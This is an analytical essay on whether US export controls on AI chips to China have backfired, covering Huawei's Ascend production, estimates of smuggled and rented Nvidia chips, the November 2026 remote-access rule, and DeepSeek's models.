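Beijing restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. Critics of the controls see this as the harm they had warned about. They argue that American rules led China to distrust American suppliers, and that money that once went to Nvidia now pays for the growth of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend series of AI chips. If they are right, the controls reduce China's compute today but create a stronger competitor later.

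### The case against the controls

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls got these companies to switch by giving them their own reason to do so.

Suppose an American chip is worth 100 to a company and a Chinese chip is worth 70. If the company sees a probability p that Washington will cut off supply and leave it with nothing, the American chip is worth 100 × (1 − p). Once p passes 30 per cent, the Chinese chip is the better choice. Relaxing the export controls will not win the company back unless it believes they will stay relaxed.

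Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF accepts in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that the controls delayed Chinese projects and raised their costs. But he thinks the controls convinced Chinese officials and companies that they had to become self-sufficient. He also thinks every customer who leaves an American supplier helps to finance its rivals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the move to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Tom's Hardware reports an analysts' forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent.

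Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and ITIF's supporters include corporations. The point about Nvidia's lost sales is also weaker than it looks. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so it can sell other buyers many of the chips that China does not get.

### The reply

Defenders of the controls answer that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. In 2014 and 2015 the government began its most ambitious programme, which has since received an estimated $150 billion of public money. It aimed for Chinese manufacturers to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent.

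*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, traces the industry's change of attitude to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply organisations on that list. Chinese efforts between 2019 and 2022 may therefore be a response to American export controls, even though they predate the current chip controls. Only the 2014 programme is clearly independent of American export controls.

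The other part of the reply is that although banning chip sales gives Huawei more customers, it cannot serve them if its manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the machines to make enough good chips. The United States and its allies restrict the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. McGuire thinks these restrictions have held SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of chipmaking, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020.

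But controls on chipmaking machines may strengthen Chinese industry in the same way as controls on chips. If SMIC cannot rely on foreign machines, Chinese toolmakers gain it as a customer.

### Did anything speed up after 2022?

The critics' claim implies that Chinese industry grew faster after the controls than its earlier path (the pre-trend) would have taken it.

The best public figures for testing this are on chipmaking machines. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share was 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Suppose, generously, that they had started from nothing in 2014 and reached 15 per cent by 2021. That is a gain of about 2.1 percentage points a year, which would have brought them to 24 per cent by 2025:

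15 + 4 × 2.1 ≈ 24

The actual share was 11 points higher, so adoption seems to have sped up. Part of the increase may be automatic, because banning some foreign machines raises the Chinese share even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since many American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing, though more slowly than they would have without Chinese efforts to replace them. The gains probably came mostly from machines that make older types of chips, which matter less for AI.

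Other measures are less useful. China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, but most of that year's production came before the new rule in October. The $150 billion is total spending since 2014, so we can't use it to tell whether spending rose faster after 2022. Huawei's output of Ascend chips has grown quickly, but many of the chips contain foreign parts.

### What the studies of listed companies found

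Economists have studied the Entity List more closely than the 2022 chip rules because it restricts some companies but not other, similar ones. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 Chinese firms on the list with unlisted firms that had similar characteristics and patents, drawn from a sample of about 28,000. The two groups followed similar trends before the listings. Afterwards, the listed firms produced fewer patents, and those patents received fewer citations. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

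That is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that restricting a company makes it more inventive. However, Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents among upstream Chinese firms, those in fields whose technology the restricted fields use. Han, Jiang and Mei reported a similar pattern in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024). Targeted firms and their customers suffered, while upstream firms became more productive and more original. This fits the growth of Chinese toolmakers, which are upstream of SMIC.

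Other research on the Entity List, however, has found that listed firms increased their research spending and patent filings. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, since a company under American restrictions may keep its inventions secret. Cao and colleagues' data on listings end in 2021, so their results cannot show how companies responded to the 2022 controls.

Some of the change in patenting came from Americans applying for fewer patents in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that their applications there fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, relative to unrestricted ones, while applications by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly.

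The main study of the cost to American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and other economists at the New York Federal Reserve and elsewhere. They identified American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had placed on the Entity List or two related lists. They compared these suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. They also examined share prices around 250 listing announcements to measure how investors reacted.

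The affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than would be expected from market movements, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, and the suppliers did not find replacement customers in America or allied countries within three years.

The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value and doesn't measure lost research. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that the companies' long-term prospects had changed less than their immediate sales. The study also covers a broad group of suppliers, mostly in electronics and industrial machinery, so their difficulty finding new customers is a poor guide to Nvidia's position during an AI boom.

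Its most useful evidence for the critics is that affected suppliers also pulled back from Chinese companies that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with these companies than they otherwise would have, and began 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese companies. They may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to a listed firm. A narrow restriction therefore gave many other Chinese companies a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere. The listed companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign ones outside the controls. Some bought more machines from ASML, until the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

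### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts production at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The new Ascend 950DT has similar memory bandwidth to Nvidia's H100 but about half the processing speed. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022.

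SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay within the 5-to-7-nanometre range until at least the end of the decade, because it cannot buy the best lithography machines and Chinese versions probably won't be ready before 2030. CSIS cites reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built such a machine, partly from old ASML components, but turning one machine into a production line could take years.

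SMIC can make up for this with larger chips, but those are more likely to contain a defect. Yield, the share of chips that work, follows a simple rule if defects are spread evenly:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of those chips worked, the same defect rate would leave only 12 per cent of 800 mm² chips working. The same formula gives a yield of 18 per cent for 665 mm² pieces of silicon, the size Huawei used in the Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent for 400 mm² pieces, the size in the Ascend 950. The higher yield is probably why Huawei made the newer pieces smaller, even though McGuire calculates that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C. SMIC's actual yields are uncertain, but SemiAnalysis calls them poor and blames the controls, an immature process and the size of the chips.

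The scarcest part in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much of that output still depends on foreign memory.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
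|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its figures for smuggled memory highly speculative. The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 4 per cent of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

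Huawei's share of the two companies' output therefore looks likely to fall. But the output that Chinese HBM can support is growing faster than Nvidia's, from about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 1% in 2028. So McGuire can truthfully say that Huawei is falling behind, and Castro that China is becoming more self-sufficient.

In December 2025, McGuire's central assumption was that Huawei would make 400,000 chips that year, and he called 800,000 very aggressive. The higher figure now looks right. But he calculated that even at that rate, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

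### Horinger and DeepSeek

One of China's largest AI data centres is a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026 that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, had cost $6.4 billion and used 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. The same number of H100s would need only about 100 megawatts, based on Sastry and colleagues' figures for an H100 cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing single sites is weak evidence about national totals, but it shows that Huawei is far from concentrating chips on the American scale.

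The need for extra electricity may not hold China back much. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as the leader in energy but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors.

There is now stronger evidence that Chinese developers can use Huawei's chips. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial customer traffic on Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours, it typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user.

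DeepSeek also reported how much the chips earn. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026), a Chinese business report, gives 117.9 yuan an hour for each Ascend chip and 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competitor, probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The Ascend chip earns 37 per cent as much, but it is also cheaper. Epoch AI's rough prices are $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. If the two chips DeepSeek compared cost the same as these, the Ascend chip earns about 74 per cent as much per dollar spent on chips. That would make it a workable substitute for serving customers, especially for a company that cannot legally buy the competitor.

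Training models on Huawei's chips is harder than running them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for an earlier model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) relayed a report in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, all for running models. 赵 has since cited several sources who say that DeepSeek will train its next model on the next generation of Ascend chips. A successful training run would be much stronger evidence of substitution than customer traffic is. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

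### Five years or fifteen

A control can reduce a target's compute for years and still leave it with more in the end than it would have had otherwise. In the invented example below, the target would have 50 per cent as much compute as the leading country if there were no control. The control cuts this to 10 per cent at first but speeds up the development of the target's own chip industry.

| Target's compute as a percentage of the leader's | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
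|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, share grows 15% a year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 81 |
| Control, share grows 8% a year | 10 | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| No control, share stays the same | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No control, share grows 3% a year | 50 | 58 | 67 | 78 |

After five years, the control looks like a success in every case. After fifteen years, it has backfired if the target's share grew by 15 per cent a year, but not if it grew by 8 per cent. If the share would have stayed flat without the control, a target growing at 15 per cent overtakes that path after 11.5 years. If it would have risen by 3 per cent a year, overtaking takes 14.6 years. China's 2014 programme is a reason to expect that its share would have risen anyway, which makes the critics' case harder to prove but does not refute it.

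The two sides judge the controls at different dates. McGuire's forecasts of Huawei's total output stop in 2027, five years after the main controls began. Epoch AI thinks that even if Chinese memory production grows at an optimistic rate, Huawei's output in 2030 will be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei's main hope of overcoming SMIC's limits is to stack layers of processor circuits, which it does not plan to do in an Ascend chip until 2030. Castro writes of the "long-term result" without naming a year, and CSIS likewise warns of long-term consequences. Fifteen years from the 2022 rule would be 2037, and current production figures can't show what will happen by then.

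The right date for judging the controls depends on their goal. A stronger Huawei in 2037 matters little if the goal is to gain time for safety work before the most dangerous systems arrive, and they arrive by 2030. But for a military lead meant to last decades, it could matter more than everything the controls achieved in their first five years.

Even if Castro is right about the past, selling more chips now might not reverse the effect, since Beijing could keep restricting imports and leave Huawei with most of its customers. Relaxing the controls on chipmaking machines would be riskier, because SMIC could use better machines to make more of the chips those customers are already waiting for.

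## Smuggled and rented chips, and the rule of November 2026

Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for China's AI developers, so they still depend heavily on Nvidia's. Some of those chips enter China illegally. Chinese companies also rent others remotely in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. Nobody keeps a full record of either, so researchers have to estimate the totals from partial evidence.

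### From documented cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate starts from a list of cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or gone to China. These cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about nine-tenths of that amount.

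In the larger case, which involves the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, the US Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to 111,000 H100s. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China (Croucher, 2026, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*).

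Epoch AI adjusts the total down for allegations that may be false or overstated, then up for smuggling that nobody noticed. It does this with thousands of random draws, but a rough version fits in three lines. Assume that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of those in the smaller cases reached China, which is close to the middle of Epoch AI's assumptions. Then assume that reports are 80 per cent accurate and that a quarter of all smuggling comes to light:

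106,000 + 55,000 + 28,000 = 189,000

189,000 × 0.8 ≈ 151,000

151,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 600,000

Epoch AI's own median from this method is about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the last step, the detection rate. A rate of 80 per cent would give 189,000 and a rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million, which covers nearly the whole range.

No data on chips support the 25 per cent. Epoch AI drew partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It reasons that chip smuggling is easier to detect than most illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but it makes the estimate very sensitive to single cases. Without the Supermicro case, the three-line version would give about 270,000 instead of 600,000, so one indictment can more than double the estimate even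 if no more chips have been smuggled.

Epoch AI's other method starts with dealers' sales in China. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise, and journalists have counted dozens of them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the average sales per dealer, then adds chips that bypass the dealers. That average is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five dealers would sell about 110,000 chips a year at 1,500 each, or 375,000 at 5,000 each. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

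Averaging random draws from the two methods produces the published median and its 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is narrower than either method's own because a high draw from one is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. Both rely on investigative journalism, and some cases appear in both, so the real range is probably wider.

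CNAS and ChinaTalk have published estimates similar to Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent. Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and sales largely from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

SemiAnalysis tried to avoid using the detection rate. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares what Taiwan, where most AI servers' chips are made, reports sending to China with what China reports receiving. China's figure for the value of Taiwanese servers is 75 times Taiwan's.

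Most of this mismatch arises innocently, because Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and an import from Taiwan in China's. If Taiwan sent $1 million of servers directly to China and $74 million through other countries, the ratio would be 75, whether or not any of the servers held banned AI chips.

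The price is better evidence. Malaysian and Indonesian records imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 for each server sent on to China, far more than an ordinary server costs. Even if most of the units were ordinary servers, AI chips could still account for most of the money. For example, if one unit in ten were a $3.5 million rack of AI chips and the rest were $10,000 office servers, the average would be $359,000 and the racks would make up 97 per cent of the money. Nanos and colleagues put the total at $11 billion or more in 2026.

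Some of that money may have gone to licensed H200s, and customs records do not separate licensed servers from smuggled ones. To estimate smuggling, an evaluator would need to subtract licensed sales shipped by the same route.

SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply that an H100 cluster uses 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.2 million H100s. The computing power would be greater if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. This is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, but that estimate only runs to the end of 2025. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 more. Adding those to Epoch AI's estimate gives 1.28 million, so the two sources may not disagree much.

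That match is encouraging but weak evidence, because each step is rough and the 1.5 gigawatt figure relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. Outsiders can check only the customs records.

### Why seizures are hard to read

The number of smuggled chips that the authorities find depends on two things:

chips found = chips smuggled × share detected

Suppose officials find 10,000 smuggled chips one year and 20,000 the next. If they detected 10 per cent of smuggled chips in both years, smuggling doubled from 100,000 chips to 200,000. If they detected 10 per cent in the first year and 40 per cent in the second, smuggling halved from 100,000 chips to 50,000. A politician could present the 20,000 chips as proof either that enforcement works or that the controls are failing.

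How much smuggling a study finds also depends on its sources. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used only government records, trade data and corporate filings. It identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. The shipments are worth about 0.5% of the alleged Supermicro diversion. Kondi says the shipment figures almost certainly understate the problem.

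Prosecutors may take a year or more to turn a suspicious shipment into a public indictment, so the latest months always have the fewest known cases and smuggling in recent years looks rarer than it was. A researcher interviewed on Bloomberg Technology said that smuggling seemed to peak between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then decline, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). It was unclear whether rules had reduced it or smugglers had become better at hiding it. SemiAnalysis's records are evidence against a decline, since the average price of servers going to China through Malaysia jumped in 2026. Licensed H200s could explain part of that jump, but so could smuggling that has not yet been prosecuted.

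Prices inside China are more informative than seizures. The premium over the foreign price should rise if better enforcement makes smuggled chips scarcer, and fall if smugglers find an easier route. EconoTimes reports that prices for controlled chips in China have gone up, which fits either tighter supply or higher demand, as Chinese developers want more chips every year. To help distinguish the two, an evaluator could compare the premium on banned chips with the prices of legal ones, because a general rise in demand should push up both.

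Investigators can also look for chips already in use. Liu reported in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips by monitoring systems linked to the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Thirty-two chips is a trivial number, but the method is useful because it doesn't depend on customs officers. Investigators can also compare two independent searches to estimate how many chips both missed, as biologists do when they count fish. If one search finds 40 smuggled servers, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, then the second search caught 30 per cent of the servers found by the first. Its own 30 servers are therefore probably about 30 per cent of the total, which would be 100. The estimate will be too low if one group of investigators follows the other's leads, because the lists will overlap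 too much.

### Renting instead of buying

Rented chips never enter China, so none of these methods counts them. Chinese companies rent an estimated 670,000 B300-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026, roughly a third of all the compute they can use. A B300-equivalent is a larger unit than the H100-equivalent used above. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has access to about 350,000 B300-equivalents in all and relies heavily on foreign data centres. DeepSeek has access to about 35,000, and a rule on rental would affect it much less.

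There is no official figure to compare with these. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the US government was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. When the government acted in November, it did not quantify the computing involved, as *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes. Any later claim about how much rental fell will therefore have to rely on outside estimates.

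Smuggling and renting also overlap. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents Bloomberg obtained in which the Chinese developer Moonshot agrees to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, one company may have smuggled the chips and another rented them, and a careless analyst could count the same chips twice, once as smuggled and once as rented.

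### What the new rule does

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, but the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change it.

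Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains the main test. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. Compute is significant above a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800:

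12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs. It applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked so that they work as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of fifty unconnected data centres, or 35,000 altogether, and stay below the limit. Those chips could run models for customers well enough, but training one large model on them would be very hard, and linking them would put them over the limit. The rule should therefore hinder training models more than running them.

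The rule also depends on what the seller knows. A customer that hides its Chinese parent behind a chain of companies may get past an honest supplier, so the rule gives Chinese developers a new reason to disguise who they are. If they do, recorded rental will fall more than actual rental.

Two other parts of the rule cover the export and manufacture of chips. Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that the US government has not approved. Factories must presume that such chips are controlled AI chips, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

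Data centres that already rent significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Until then, many of the rented chips may keep running much as before. Data centres that keep renting it out without a licence after that "face future export restrictions".

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks had put loans for related projects on hold, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If these reports are right, the rule will have some of its effect before the Bureau refuses any licences.

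### The Megaspeed case

The Megaspeed case shows why a rule aimed only at smuggling or only at rental would leave a gap. Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and Kondi puts its imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. Investigators have asked whether some of those chips went to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to other chips. Before November, renting out the chips was generally legal, but sending them to China was not.

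In late November, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a Chinese data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including a rack of 72 of its most powerful models. This makes it more likely that people around the company diverted some chips. It does not show that the 50,000 missing chips are in China, since a few racks would hold only a small part of them and these chips may have come from elsewhere.

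The case also shows how official enforcement figures can mislead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the Bureau, and put off adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on 23 November. A chart of companies listed each month would show a jump in November, but the suspected diversion was much older.

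### Predictions to record now

Most evaluations of the controls have had to reconstruct people's expectations after the results were in. The new rule is a better test because forecasters published their expectations in its first weeks. Rhodium Group projected the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies, under two sets of policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
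|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China: it may rent through large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The strict scenario doubles a gap of 6 to 1. News reports could easily turn this into a prediction that the November rule will double the gap, but Rhodium Group's scenario also requires effective action against smuggling and the withdrawal of H200 licences. The rule alone should do less. If Chinese companies lost the third of their compute that they rent, and nothing else changed, the ratio would go from 6 to 1 to 9 to 1:

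6 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 9

A gap of 9 to 1 in 2027 would therefore be a success for the rule, even though it falls well short of Rhodium Group's 12 to 1. A gap of 6 to 1 would not refute the forecast if Washington had kept licensing H200s and let smuggling continue. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two scenarios. An evaluator should therefore record which of the three policies the government carried out, as well as the ratio that followed.

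The 2027 ratio is a better test of policy than the 2030 ratio because Chinese factories will have had less time to affect it. For 2030, a ratio of 5 to 1 appears in both rows, once with strict enforcement and fast Chinese chip production and once with deals and slow production. Someone who knew only that ratio could not tell which policy the United States had followed.

Analysts have also forecast how far Chinese models could lag behind American ones. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months in its headline. But two weeks earlier, Dan Wang had put the existing American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency. A nine-month lag in 2027 could mean that the rule had added three months or that nothing had changed. "Up to nine" also allows any smaller number. To be testable, the forecast would need a starting lag,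 a set of tests for measuring it, a date, and the lag expected without the rule.

### Comparing developers by how much they rent

A national ratio can't separate the rule's effect from everything else that happens to Chinese AI in 2027. Comparing companies within China can help, because some developers rent a much larger share of their compute than others.

Suppose that one developer rented 60 per cent of its compute abroad before the rule and another rented 10 per cent. A year later, the first has 20 per cent more compute and the second has 50 per cent more. The first developer's rented share was 50 percentage points higher and its growth was 30 points lower, so each extra point of rented compute reduced its compute growth by 0.6 percentage points. If that held for the whole industry, which rents about a third of its compute, the rule would have reduced growth by about 20 points. Researchers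 could then repeat the comparison with the performance of the developers' models, which matters more but takes longer to change.

Researchers should measure developers' exposure to the rule with data from before companies began to prepare for it. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the plan in August, three months before the rule took effect. By early November Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), though the Reuters story it discusses relied on three unnamed people. If a developer rented heavily in October because it feared the rule, October figures would overstate its usual dependence on rented chips, so July figures would be safer.

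ByteDance and DeepSeek, the obvious pair, make a poor comparison on their own. ByteDance is about ten times as large and can outbid others for scarce chips. It also runs recommendation systems for its apps, which the rule exempts, so some of its rented compute may not be at risk. If ByteDance replaces lost rentals by buying chips inside China, it will raise the price for DeepSeek too, and the difference between the two companies will understate the damage. Including Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu would help, although six companies are still too few to rule out chance.

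The most serious confounder is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers tightened their defences against distillation by Chinese companies just as the government restricted chip rental. If the companies that rented most also distilled most, comparing them by rental alone would overstate the chip rule's effect by including some of the harm caused by those defences. Researchers also need to record how much each developer depended on distillation, and look for companies that relied on only rental or only distillation. If heavy renters that did little distillation fall behind, the chip rule is the likelier cause.

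Huawei's growth biases the comparison too. DeepSeek has put more work than most into running its models on Huawei's chips, so if Huawei's production rises in 2027, DeepSeek may pull ahead of heavy renters even if the rule has little effect. Stockpiles make the rule look less effective than it is, because a company that bought extra chips in advance can keep training for months after losing its rented ones. Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping H200s to China nearly coincided with the rule and probably hurt different companies. A researcher could correct for some of this by tracking each developer's Huawei chips, stockpiles and rented chips separately, but companies seldom publish these figures.

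### Tencent's delay

The earliest reports fit what the rule's supporters had predicted. In November Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) reportedly delayed a release because of the new restrictions. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba also expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and said it would train its next model on Chinese chips. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted by EconoTimes, blamed the American controls for the slowdown and thought DeepSeek might cope better than most.

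Tencent's announcement is still weak evidence about the rule. It came in the month the rule took effect, and existing data centres had until February to get a licence. Suppliers may have cut Tencent off early, or Tencent may have changed its plans because it expected to lose access, and either would be a real effect of the rule. But developers often postpone models because training went badly or the model tested poorly, and American controls are a convenient explanation for a company with impatient shareholders. The H200 halt and the crackdown on distillation could also have contributed.

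If Tencent's plans from before August gave a release date and the amount of rented compute the model needed, an evaluator could see how long the release had been delayed and whether the missing chips were the ones the rule covers. The delay would be even stronger evidence of the rule's effect if developers that rented little compute released their models on time.

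## DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the lag in capability

Tencent's late model counts in the controls' favour, but critics can cite two better-known models. In January 2025 and again in July 2026, a Chinese start-up released a model close to the best American ones, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. A strong model alone can't show that, because we also need to know how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls.

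### What DeepSeek and Moonshot built

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, only four months after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, a kind that works through a problem in steps before answering. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) describes DeepSeek's models as broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

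DeepSeek reported that V3, the model underneath R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. A company with 10,000 H800s could finish that run in 12 days. The $5.6 million leaves out experiments, failed runs and salaries, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. Some of these were reportedly H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide them. But many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks compensate for slow data exchange between chips, the H800's particular weakness, so it probably did train V3 on H800s.

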